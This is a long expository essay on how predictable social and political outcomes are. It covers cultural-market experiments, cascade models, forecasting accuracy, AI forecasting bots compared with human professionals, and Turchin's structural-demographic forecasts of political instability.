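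The experiment had two versions. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, people who could see the download counts also saw the songs in a single column with the most popular at the top, which made popularity much more noticeable. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) lists the results. Inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs are equally popular and approaches 1 if one song gets all the downloads. Unpredictability is the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds.

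| | Inequality | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|
| First version, no counts | 0.25 | 0.5 pp |
| First version, counts shown | 0.35 | 0.8 pp |
| Second version, no counts | 0.20 | 0.4 pp |
| Second version, counts shown and songs ranked | 0.51 | 1.3 pp |

The average song had a market share of 2.1%, so the typical difference of 1.3 percentage points between worlds was large. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and Watts later repeated the experiment with 2,930 participants, most of them aged 35 or over, and got similar results.

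The eight worlds offered the same songs to groups that differed only by chance. Someone who had studied the songs and the participants' tastes would therefore have had to make the same forecast for all eight. If a song's share was 6% in one world and 2% in another, that forecast would have been wrong in at least one of them, and knowing more about songs or listeners in general could not have removed the error. Knowing exactly who would arrive in each world, in what order and in what mood might have helped, but nobody could know this beforehand because the assignment was random.

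Krumme and colleagues found that the counts changed which songs people tried but not their chance of downloading a song once they had heard it. They reproduced the results with a version of the Pólya urn, in which the chance that the next listener tries song i is proportional to

V × (αA + D)

where V is the visibility of the song's position on the screen, A is the appeal of its title, D is its number of downloads so far, and α is a constant. A smaller α means that downloads outweigh titles sooner. The constant that fitted best was 900 for the first version and 200 for the second.

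The researchers then simulated a market with 100,000 listens, about 40 times as many as in each real world in the second version of the experiment. Unpredictability fell to about 1% of its earlier value when counts were hidden, because random differences in individual choices averaged out. With visible counts, it fell only from 1.2 to 0.8 points, because people were following one another.

### Whether quality wins in the end

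The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt thinks researchers have made too much of these early accidents. He argues in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019) that an inferior option keeps its lead only if new people choose it at least as often as earlier people did. Suppose 15% of people would choose a bad product on their own, but by chance 95% of the first buyers choose it. If later buyers go halfway between their own tastes and the crowd's, 55% will choose it. Once there are as many later buyers as early ones, the product's overall share falls to 75%. The next buyers see this lower share, so only 45% choose it, and its lead continues to shrink.

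Van de Rijt split the downloads in each Music Lab world into an earlier and a later half. In 15 of the 16 worlds, the songs' popularity matched their quality better in the later half. In the first version of the experiment, the average correlation between the popularity and quality rankings rose from about 0.63 to 0.77, close to the 0.79 he would have expected if nobody had seen the download counts. In the second version, it rose from about 0.58 to 0.66, compared with an expected 0.75. He also ran an online experiment in which people chose between pairs of items, such as wallpapers or election candidates, after he had made the less popular option look popular. He ran it long enough for the choices to settle, and the better option eventually won every time.

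This is good evidence against the idea that popularity has little to do with quality. But the songs' popularity ranking can approach their quality ranking while their market shares still differ a lot between worlds, as in the long simulation by Krumme and colleagues. Correction also takes time, and a film may leave cinemas before it happens. Van de Rijt limits his argument to cases where unpopular options remain easy to find and their unpopularity doesn't make them less useful. This excludes a bookshop with limited shelf space, where unpopular books are hard to find, and a messaging app, which is less useful if none of your friends use it.

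### Skill and luck on Twitter

Martin and colleagues applied their formula for the maximum R², described earlier, to success. They call everything stable about an item or its author "skill", including the item's quality and its fit with the audience, and the remaining randomness "luck". With perfect knowledge of skill, the maximum R² ranges from 0, if success is all luck, to 1, if it is all skill.

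To find out where Twitter lies between these extremes, Martin and colleagues took 852 million tweets with links from February 2015 and tried to predict how many times users would share each one. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last. Information about the content gave an R² below 0.05, even when it included how well the same link had done before. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave almost 0.2. Adding the user's past success raised this to 0.42, or 0.48 for the tweets with the most complete information. The user's past success alone did nearly as well as everything together.

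The best model therefore left over half of the variance unexplained. The plateau suggests that luck plays a large part, but the researchers acknowledge that someone might still find better information or a better method. So they also simulated 8 billion cascades on an artificial network of 7 million users, where they knew everything except how chance would play out. Each post had a fixed infectiousness, the average number of new people each sharer passed it on to.

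When all posts were equally infectious, at a level that produced cascades of realistic average size, perfect knowledge of the post and its author gave an R² of 0.93. When infectiousness averaged 0.2 and varied by 15% between posts, the highest possible R² fell to 0.60 even with perfect knowledge, probably because more infectious posts produce larger cascades, whose sizes vary more.

Errors in judging quality lower the ceiling on prediction further. With an infectiousness of 0.3, increasing the error in the forecaster's estimate of quality from 20% to 30% of the true value reduced the best possible R² from 0.8 to below 0.6. Spreading magnifies such errors. If each sharer of a post brings in 0.90 others on average, the post reaches 10 people in total, including its author, but at 0.95 it reaches 20.

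Martin and colleagues conclude that their predictions came close to the realistic limit on accuracy. Their simulations support this only loosely, because the simulated limit depends heavily on how much posts differ in infectiousness, and real people do not pass on posts with a fixed probability. But the simulations do show that even perfect knowledge of each post's infectiousness would not make its spread fully predictable.

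A cascade is much easier to forecast once it has started, because the forecast can use the results of early luck. In the Pólya urn, the best possible R² for the final share of red balls is n/(n + 2) after n draws. It is 0 at the start, 0.83 after 10 draws and 0.98 after 98. Every draw follows the same random rule, but the early draws have the most effect on the final share. High accuracy at predicting which posts will keep spreading is therefore no evidence that anyone could have picked them in advance.

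### Steering without a forecast

Someone may be able to start a cascade without predicting it. In the version of Granovetter's crowd where only one person riots, an organiser who knows nobody's threshold could start a full riot by hiring one troublemaker. That would bring the number of rioters to two, which is enough for the two people with threshold 2 to join, and then everybody else.

An early intervention also changes the expected outcome more than a late one. Adding one red ball to the Pólya urn before the first draw, when it holds one ball of each colour, raises the expected final share of red from 50% to 67%. Adding it when the urn holds 50 balls of each colour raises the expected share by only half a percentage point.

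False popularity counts can raise a weak song's downloads, but the effect may not last. In an experiment published in 2008, Salganik and Watts let download counts build up without interference in two Music Lab worlds and then reversed them. They swapped the count and position of the most popular song with those of the least popular, the second most popular with the second least popular, and so on. At first, weaker songs gained downloads that their quality would not have earned. But when van de Rijt reanalysed the 20 pairs in which the swap had favoured the worse song, he found that the better song had regained ground in every pair. Among the later participants, the song that had been most popular before the swap was already ahead of the one that had been least popular, by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other. The experiment ended before the recovery was complete, so false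 counts may still help someone who needs only a brief lead.

Outside the laboratory, van de Rijt and others donated to crowdfunding projects that had not yet received any money. Projects that got four donations from the researchers attracted about eight times as many further donations as projects that got none. But they did not do significantly better than projects that got one, and they were no more likely to reach their funding goals.

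A persuader could instead make many attempts and back the ones that catch on. The chance that a Pólya urn ends up more than 90% red is 10%, but the chance that at least one of 20 urns does is 88%. Early results would show which urns were promising. This helps a record company that will be happy with any hit, or a campaign with 20 slogans for the same candidate, but it is much less useful to someone who needs one particular idea to win.

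Watts calls a similar approach "measure and react". *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2015) tested it on a simulated market with 50 songs. A program estimated each song's quality from how often people downloaded it after listening, then arranged the list to maximize downloads. In the main test, the best song got about ten times as many downloads as any other, and the results hardly varied between runs. When the program instead ranked songs by downloads, the best song sometimes flopped.

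So whoever controls the list can make a market much more predictable for themselves than it is for an outsider. The simulated program had an easy task because it promoted songs people already liked, whereas promoting a bad song would mean working against their tastes. But a real platform's owner could also make the better songs hard to find, and van de Rijt's correction depends on people being able to find them.

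Popularity also affects what people make. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), 1,008 people took turns choosing a small black-and-white image and altering it. When they could see how often others had chosen each image, they favoured popular ones and made smaller changes, and the starting image influenced later ones for longer. The effect of an early push might therefore last longer where people build on one another's work than where they only choose from a fixed list.

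### Crowds of AI agents

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the Music Lab design with 168,480 AI agents based on 13 language models. Each agent received a persona with an age, a country and favourite kinds of music. It chose four of 48 new songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, one world hid earlier recommendations, eight showed them beside songs in random order, and eight showed them beside songs ranked by recommendations.

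The agents followed the crowd much more than people had. On average, visible counts moved their choices away from their independent preferences about nine times as far as in the human experiment when the songs were in random order, and four times as far when they were ranked. The difference in unpredictability was smaller. Models that reason before answering were slightly less predictable than people on average, though three of them, including GPT-5, were slightly more predictable when the songs were ranked. The other models were more than twice as unpredictable as people. The AI crowds also didn't tend to drift back towards quality as human crowds did. With ranked songs, the average change in the match between popularity and quality was close to zero.

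Some of this gap may come from the experiment's design. The agents read lyrics while the people listened to music, and every agent in a world was a copy of the same model. Copies may have weaker or more similar preferences than real teenagers, which would let the counts influence their choices more. Hashemi and colleagues accept that only a matching experiment with people could separate these explanations. More capable models also herded less. A model's score on a general intelligence index had a correlation of −0.85 with the size of the shift when songs were ranked, so newer models may behave more like people.

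For now, a persuader who tested a campaign on a crowd of AI agents would probably overestimate how much an early lead would help. Even a perfect simulation of the audience would produce different winners on different runs, as the eight human worlds did. The persuader could use it to learn how often a song becomes a hit, but not to predict whether it will be one this time.

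## How far ahead political and economic events can be forecast

Each election, recession or war happens only once, so nobody can rerun it as the Music Lab researchers reran their song market. A single forecast is also hard to judge, because a forecaster who gave an event a 70% chance may have been exactly right even if it didn't happen. Researchers therefore score many forecasts and average the results.

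The usual choice is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a government a 70% chance of falling within a year. If it falls, the score is 0.3², or 0.09. If it survives, the score is 0.7², or 0.49. A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

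Forecasters get the best (lowest) average score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says so will average 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 90% will average 0.25. Even a forecaster who knows the exact odds can't average below 0.21 on such events. A good score may therefore mean only that the questions were easy, and comparisons are fair only between people who answered the same ones.

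### Tetlock's experts and the superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from political and economic experts, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Collins's summary of the book, the experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years' experience. They rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes, such as growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but barely more accurate than giving each outcome a one-in-three chance. They were no more accurate in their own field than outside it.

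How the forecasters thought mattered more. "Hedgehogs", who explained everything with one big idea, did worse than "foxes", who combined many small ones. When events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% of the amount probability theory required, and hedgehogs by only 19%.

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) rejects many readers' conclusion that the book proved forecasting hopeless beyond a few years. Accuracy fell as forecasts reached further ahead, but the rate varied with the region, the period and the subject, and the main study had no forecasts more than five years ahead.

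Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran forecasting tournaments in which most questions resolved within a year. Tetlock's team recruited thousands of volunteers and called the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary volunteers looking 100 days ahead. Skill evidently lets people forecast considerably further ahead, at least within the first year.

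The 2024 paper examined much longer-range forecasts, which experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They covered two things that change slowly, national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell faster over time for borders, where expertise had not helped at short range. The evidence is thin because few countries changed status. The specialists' advantage grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, and disappeared when they rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war. Tetlock and colleagues also acknowledge that their samples were small and that forecasters had little time to think.

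A worse score at longer range does not always mean that forecasters know less. If an event has a chance f of happening each year, its chance of happening at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

An event with a 1% annual chance has a 4.9% chance of happening within five years and a 22% chance within 25. A forecaster who knew these odds exactly would average a Brier score of 0.047 on the five-year question and 0.173 on the 25-year one, which is nearly four times worse even though the forecaster knows the odds equally well in both cases. A fairer test is to check whether forecasters at longer range still beat someone who knows only how often such events occur.

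### Growth, inflation and war

Economic forecasts lose most of their value within about two years. The US Federal Reserve publishes the typical size of past errors alongside its projections. In its midyear tables from the years before the pandemic, the typical error was a little over 1 percentage point for the current year's growth and about 2 points for each of the next two years. Growth had varied around its average by slightly less than 2 points, so beyond the current year, simply predicting the average would have been about as accurate.

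Recessions account for many of the worst errors. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018), Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani studied 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. The average private forecast had predicted only five of the 153 recessions by April of the year before. Forecasters usually sensed during a recession year that something was wrong, but they underestimated how bad it was until the year was nearly over.

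Inflation forecasts had a smaller typical error, about 1 percentage point, largely because inflation was stable. Forecasters can look skilful during a long calm period just by predicting that it will continue. In December 2020, Federal Reserve officials expected prices to rise by about 1.8% in 2021, but prices rose by more than 5%.

Persistence also makes armed conflict easier to predict. In *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050* (2013), Håvard Hegre and colleagues fitted a model to data up to 2000 and used it to predict which countries would have an internal conflict in 2007 to 2009. The model identified 79% of the cases and wrongly flagged 8.5% of the peaceful ones. That is impressive seven to nine years ahead, though a forecaster who knew only that poor countries with a recent war often have another would catch many of the same cases. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* (2022),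 by Samuel Bazzi and colleagues, used unusually detailed local records from Colombia and Indonesia. Its models reliably identified the places where violence persisted but were poor at predicting new outbreaks or escalations.

Hegre's team also expected the share of countries with internal conflicts to fall from about 15% in 2009 to 7% by 2050. So far conflict has become more common instead, and 2024 had more conflicts involving a state than any year since 1946. Knowing which countries were most at risk did not enable the team to predict how many would have conflicts. Totals are easy to predict when cases are independent, but a change in relations between great powers can affect dozens of countries at once.

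### How a predictability horizon works

A predictability horizon is the distance beyond which a forecast does no better than the long-run average. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. If the error starts at e and doubles every d months, it reaches the largest tolerable size, E, after

T = d × log₂(E/e)

months. Suppose errors double monthly and today's measurements are off by 1% of the tolerable error. The forecast is then useful for 6.6 months. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten months, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Another thousandfold improvement adds ten more.

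This calculation applies to society only if errors there really grow exponentially, and the evidence for that is patchy. Meteorologists can run their equations from two slightly different starting points and watch the results diverge, but nobody has equations for a society that are good enough to do this. Tetlock and colleagues mention the comparison with weather as a reason others have given for pessimism, but their own data cannot test it. Economists looked for chaos in economic and financial data in the 1980s and 1990s but found no convincing evidence, partly because their records were too short and noisy to settle the matter.

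In an epidemic forecast, an error in the growth rate compounds over time. Suppose 1,000 people are infected, and a forecaster expects cases to grow by 40% a week, but they actually grow by 30%. After ten weeks the forecast is about 28,900 and the real number is about 13,800. After twenty weeks the forecast is more than four times too high. Granovetter's thought experiment about a riot showed how a tiny difference can also matter in a crowd.

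Forecasts can also fail because of new shocks, even when old errors don't grow. If a price moves up or down by about 1 point a month for unrelated reasons, the typical error after 16 months is 4 points (the square root of 16, times 1), even if the starting price was known perfectly. Learning about the shocks beforehand would reduce the error, and this is possible for some of them. Intelligence on Russian preparations allowed American officials to warn publicly of an imminent invasion of Ukraine for weeks before it began in February 2022, while many outside experts doubted it would happen.

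Errors in economic growth forecasts level off for forecasts made more than about a year ahead, which either chaos or unforeseen shocks could explain. The difference matters because a superior forecaster could do little about chaos but might discover many shocks while they were still plans. Human affairs probably have no single forecasting horizon, since borders stay the same for decades while economic growth becomes hard to forecast within two years.

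### Revolutions and concealed preferences

Some events are hard to foresee because people hide the information needed to predict them. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran made this argument about the fall of communism in eastern Europe. Fear can lead people living under a repressive government to express opinions of it that are far from their private ones, which Kuran calls preference falsification. A country where nearly everyone hates the government but thinks they are alone can therefore look the same as one where nearly everyone supports it.

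Each person will protest openly once enough others do, as in the threshold models described earlier, but here people have a reason to conceal their thresholds. They may not even know their own thresholds, because they have never faced the choice. A small protest can reveal how many others are unhappy, which leads more people to join and reveals more discontent.

Early in 1990 a polling institute asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said yes, 18% said yes but not so quickly, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. Most of the people whose own decisions made the revolution had not foreseen it, so the failure to predict it cannot be fully explained by foreign experts being out of touch.

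Kuran adds that revolutions look inevitable in hindsight. Once the old government has fallen, its former supporters have good reason to say they always opposed it, so historians who interview them find widespread discontent. Anyone who trains a forecasting model on such accounts will overestimate how visible the warning signs were.

Some of this ignorance can be overcome. Confidential surveys of young people by East German researchers showed commitment to the official ideology collapsing in the late 1980s. A government that reads private messages could learn more, and so could an AI that people confide in. Either would then know that a revolution was possible, which is valuable, but the timing would still be hard to predict because it can depend on accidents that no survey of private opinion would reveal. On 9 November 1989 an East German official, Günter Schabowski, misread his notes at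 a press conference and announced that citizens could travel abroad immediately. Crowds went to the Berlin Wall, and the guards opened it that night.

### How well machines forecast in late 2026

AI systems now compete with the best human forecasters, mostly on questions that resolve within a few months. An AI came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest run by the forecasting website Metaculus. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer contest, a human was second, and bots held five of the top ten places. It likens such contests to exhibition matches.

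Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, which qualify on a separate set of questions. The site combines each group's forecasts and scores the bots by

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the history:

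| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

A score of −20 means that when the bots gave the true outcome a 50% chance, the professionals typically gave it 61%. In summer 2026 the equivalent figures were 50% and 50.1%, a statistical tie. Four of the ten professionals still individually finished above every bot, compared with nine in the spring.

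Another test, ForecastBench, supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. But the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate how those people would have done on later questions.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters had also worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but both points are fair. Its statement that Metaculus's professionals win "by a large margin" was out of date by 2026. The objection about teamwork doesn't apply to the Metaculus comparison, because the professionals could see and discuss each other's forecasts. They also had three days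 per question, while the bots had an hour and a half.

### Passing humans or meeting a shared ceiling

Parity between bots and people could mean that the bots are about to overtake people, or that both have run out of useful information. The bots improved rapidly up to spring 2026 and only slightly that summer, but the results are too noisy to tell whether they have reached a plateau. In the spring, with 99 questions, the 95% confidence interval around the bots' score was about plus or minus 3.6 points. Metaculus would need about 1,300 questions to narrow that to plus or minus 1 point.

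*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) gives some support to the idea of a shared ceiling. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the current price. In the study, none of 527 entries beat the price they were shown, after allowing for the number of tests. The closest were a leading AI system and the superforecasters' median. Good Judgment points out that forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, so some machines may do well on these questions mainly by copying.

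But a market price reflects only what its traders know, and failing to beat it on a limited number of questions doesn't prove that nobody could. Good Judgment says its own forecasters have consistently beaten the market on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. Even a perfect forecaster, though, can gain little where the market is already confident and usually correct. In September 2025, Good Judgment's forecasters were certain of a cut, correctly, while the market gave it a little over 90%. Against a market price of 92%, certainty improves the Brier score by only 0.0064, and would have worsened it by far more if the cut had not come.

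De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks AI forecasting systems can still improve a lot. Some can't open web pages that people read easily, which should be fairly simple to fix. He expects their mistakes with probability and occasional overconfidence to be harder to fix, but points out that human forecasters have the same faults. The systems also collect information that few humans would bother to find. The company's system read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia and followed Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travels. This is a good reason to expect further gains, though mostly on questions where someone has already published the relevant facts.

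Simply adding more machines does not seem to help. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) had a language model make economic forecasts in the roles of many people. The typical spread of its forecasts was below 0.001 percentage points, whereas human forecasters' estimates of the current year's unemployment rate had a spread of 0.17. Combining forecasts is useful when the forecasters know different things or make different mistakes, but these forecasts all came from one model with the same knowledge and errors.

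### What longer questions would show

Questions about events further ahead would better distinguish the two explanations. If people and machines both become no more accurate than a simple base rate at the same time horizon, they have probably reached the same limit. If machines still beat the base rate at two years and human forecasters don't, the human record is a poor guide to how far ahead events can be forecast.

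One study suggests that skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to longer ranges. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, had about 30 language models forecast numbers that grow ever faster and may then suddenly fall. One test used 1,339 measles seasons in American states before the vaccine. Each model saw 12 weeks of case numbers and forecast a range for later weeks. Two weeks ahead, more capable models were more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.64 between capability and accuracy. At 20 weeks the correlation was −0.41, so more capable models tended to do worse.

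These models detected the growth but extended it too far. Their low estimates were about the same as other models', while their high estimates kept rising past the point where the real epidemic peaked. In simulated data with steady growth and the same kind of crash, more capable models forecast better, as usual. Given price data from Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stop it, then extended the trend to an estimate about seven million times too high.

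Scoring forecasts on yes-or-no questions hides how far they missed. Suppose two models each give a 60% chance of more than 1,000 cases, and the true number turns out to be 500. Both get a Brier score of 0.36, even if one model's most likely number was 3,000 and the other's was 300,000. When Merrill and colleagues used a score that takes into account the whole range of predicted values, the ranking of the models they scored reversed.

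These tests differ from ordinary forecasting because the models had little or no time to reason and usually saw numbers without being told what they measured. Naming the country and date turned the correlation positive for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation. The pattern was stronger in a subset where the models reasoned at length about data from a strategy game. The fault may well be correctable, since a capable model does not have to extrapolate a trend. It is therefore weak evidence of a fixed limit on forecasting, but a good reason not to assume that a system that matches professionals three months ahead would also match them three years ahead.

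A direct test will be slow because, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out, a proper experiment on ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years. Researchers could get earlier answers by training a model only on text from before some past date and asking it about what came next, provided that no later information had slipped into the text. They would have to choose questions without favouring events that are famous because they were surprising. They would also need human forecasts from the same date for comparison, such as those Tetlock collected from experts. In 1997 he also asked his experts about the risk of nuclear war over the next 50 and 100 years, and the 100-year forecasts can be scored in 2097.

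## Whether history can become a predictive science

In forecasting tournaments, people predict one event at a time. The search for laws that show where whole societies are heading is much older. The English historian Henry Thomas Buckle argued in the 1850s that such laws must exist, because the numbers of murders in France and suicides in London hardly changed from year to year, although each was a personal decision. Karl Marx believed he had found the laws by which capitalism would give way to socialism.

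Isaac Asimov imagined a predictive science of history in his Foundation stories, which began to appear in 1942. In them, the mathematician Hari Seldon uses a science called psychohistory to forecast the fall of a galactic empire and the centuries that follow. Asimov based psychohistory on an analogy with a gas, whose pressure obeys simple laws even though nobody can track a single molecule. Psychohistory works only on enormous populations, and only if they don't know what it predicts.

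Peter Turchin, who trained as an ecologist, calls his real-world attempt at a predictive science of history cliodynamics, after Clio, the Greek muse of history. In *Human Unpredictability is Overrated*, Turchin (2026) agrees that nobody could see as far ahead as Seldon, but he blames chaos rather than free will. He points out that the number of Americans who will kill themselves in a year can be predicted to within a small margin, although nobody can predict who they will be. But suicide is a favourable example because people mostly decide on it independently, whereas rioters and revolutionaries copy one another. Cliodynamics therefore needs causes that push many people in the same direction, slowly enough for researchers to measure them beforehand.

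### From low wages to revolt

The sociologist Jack Goldstone proposed such causes in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991), and Turchin and others developed his ideas into structural-demographic theory. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) summarises the version for farming societies. Population grows until land runs short and incomes fall to subsistence, then famine, disease and war kill enough people to make land plentiful again. The review sees many reasons to doubt that this would carry over to modern America, where few people farm. Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, puts a surplus of workers in place of the shortage of land:

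1. The supply of workers grows faster than the demand for them, so wages fall behind the economy as a whole. In the United States, baby boomers and immigrants swelled the workforce from the late 1960s, and Turchin dates the end of growth in real wages to 1978.
2. There are more people in their twenties, and more of them live in cities, where they can organise easily.
3. Low wages enrich employers and give some commoners a chance to make fortunes. More people then hold or expect elite positions, such as high public office, than there are positions to fill.
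4. The elite splits. Some of those who miss out become "counter-elites", who turn against the existing order and can lead a discontented public.
5. The government sinks into debt and loses the public's trust, which leaves it less able to cope with either group.

Turchin combines these pressures into a Political Stress Indicator:

stress = M × E × F

M = (1/w) × (share of people in cities) × (share aged 20 to 29)

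E = e/ε

F = (government debt/GDP) × (share of people who distrust the government)

M measures the potential to mobilise the masses, E the potential to mobilise the elite, and F the state's distress. The variable w is a worker's wage divided by GDP per person, e is the elite's share of the population, and ε is average elite income divided by GDP per person.

Turchin assumes that the parts should be multiplied and does not derive this. Because they are multiplied, the index would be zero for a government with no debt, however poor and angry its people were. Moderate trouble in all three parts can also matter as much as severe trouble in one, since raising all three by 26% doubles the index, and so does doubling one of them. If Turchin had averaged the parts instead, starting from equal values, the first change would have raised the index by 26% and the second by 33%. Errors multiply too, so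 if each of the seven ingredients were wrong by 10% in the direction that raises stress, the index would be about twice as high as it should be. The index also has no natural scale, so no particular value marks the point at which a revolution should begin.

Direct figures on elites are rare, so Turchin calculates their numbers and incomes from wages:

yearly change in e = μ₀ × (w₀ − w)/w

ε = (1 − λw)/e

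Here λ is the share of the population in the labour force, w₀ is the wage level at which the elite neither grows nor shrinks, and μ₀ sets how fast the elite responds. Putting the second equation into the formula for E gives e²/(1 − λw), so doubling the elite's share of the population quadruples E. Because E is calculated mostly from past wages, a rise in E is not separate evidence that elites were multiplying.

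Stachowiak and Pasek (2024), in *Political Stress Index of Poland*, applied these equations to a new country. When they set the elite at 10% of Poles in 1990, the modelled share fell to 2% by 2020. When they matched it to the observed figure for 1998, it was negative by 2020, and with data going back to 1950 it reached 93% in the 1990s. Turchin had written that the choice of constants moves the turning points by only a few years. That may be true, but a negative share or one of 93% can't be right whatever the constants. The index still matched the fall of communism remarkably well. But a version that used real data on elite jobs and pay declined slightly after 2010, while Polish politics was becoming more polarised.

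### The forecast of 2010

The theory's best-known test began early in 2010, when the journal *Nature* asked scientists what they expected of the next decade. In *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020*, Turchin (2020) recalls that he sent in his results for the United States because they frightened him. In the published letter, he wrote that instability was "likely" to grow in the United States and western Europe over the next ten years.

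The idea of a peak around 2020 comes more from a different pattern. Turchin (2012), in *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010*, analysed 1,590 riots, lynchings and other violent events. He found a cycle of about 50 years, with peaks near 1870, 1920 and 1970, as well as a very long wave. Three peaks are very little evidence for a cycle. There was also no peak around 1820, when the cycle would predict one, and no such pattern appears in Chinese history.

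In *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (2020), Turchin and Korotayev judged the forecast accurate. They counted anti-government demonstrations and riots of more than about 100 people in an international archive of news reports. In both the United States and Britain, the yearly counts fell to very low levels before 2010 and then rose sharply, about tenfold in the United States. They finished the analysis by January 2020, before the pandemic and the protests over the killing of George Floyd, so those events did not produce the result.

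But the forecast was vague. It didn't say how instability would be measured or how large the increase would be, and it gave no probability beyond "likely". A rise in strikes, riots or assassinations could have counted as a success. Turchin and Korotayev chose their two measures ten years later, on the reasonable ground that revolutions and purges are too rare in Western democracies to show a trend. The American increase was mostly in peaceful demonstrations, which were five times as frequent as riots after 2010, whereas riots had dominated in the late 1960s.

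It's also unclear how surprising the increase was. Turchin and Korotayev compare their forecast with the view of commentators who had declared that violence was over, at least in mature Western democracies. That view is a weak benchmark, because unrest in these countries had been falling for 25 to 40 years, and after a very calm period a rise is more likely than a further fall. If levels of unrest in different decades were unrelated, and the 2000s were the calmest of five decades, the chance that the 2010s would be less calm would have been five in six. They are related, so the true chance was probably lower, but a forecaster with no theory of elites could also reasonably have called an increase likely.

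Turchin and Korotayev warn against forecasting by counting the years since the last outbreak. Yet they also say that peaceful periods of 25 to 50 years are common and, in the cases studied closely, have always ended in violence. Someone who knew only that would have expected violence soon. The index adds something only if it predicts better than this simple rule, and one decade is too short to show that it does.

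Protests also increased in France, Italy and Spain, with very similar timing, though Turchin and Korotayev had no worked-out models for those countries. Shared structural pressures might explain the similarity, but so might the financial crisis of 2008 and the spread of social media, which reached all five countries at about the same time. Because the increases may have common causes, the five countries are closer to one independent test than to five.

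Turchin was not the only person making forecasts. History News Network's *History as a giant data set* describes others, published in *Nature* a few weeks earlier, that by 2020 devices would read people's search queries from their brain signals and crops would double their biomass in three hours. Few people remember those. If ten people each make an independent forecast with a 30% chance of success, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them will seem prescient. Turchin's work also gave more than one date. The blog Overcoming Bias noted at the time that his 50-year cycle pointed to 2020, while a longer one pointed to the decades around 2040. It concluded that the evidence should "mildly" raise expectations of instability, which still seems about right.

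### Putting numbers on it

After critics asked for something more quantitative, Turchin proposed a better test in January 2017. In *A Quantitative Prediction for Political Violence in the 2020s*, he predicted that within five years the United States would have more than 100 violent events in which someone died, and more than 5 deaths per million people. If violence did not pass these thresholds by 2025, he wrote, the theory was wrong.

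In *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction*, Turchin announced in 2026 that his prediction had come true, because the latest five-year period had just exceeded 100 events, but he did not mention the threshold for deaths. Seshat's *US Political Violence Database*, the source of his count, lists 97 events and 349 deaths between January 2021 and July 2025. That is about 1 death per million people, a fifth of what he had predicted, so the theory failed one of the two tests he set in 2017.

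He had given some reasons for caution in advance. Doctors now save many gunshot victims who would once have died, and a single disaster can dominate the total. The Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 killed 168 people, nearly half as many as died in all the events on the recent list. But to account for the whole gap, medicine would have had to save about four out of every five people who would otherwise have died.

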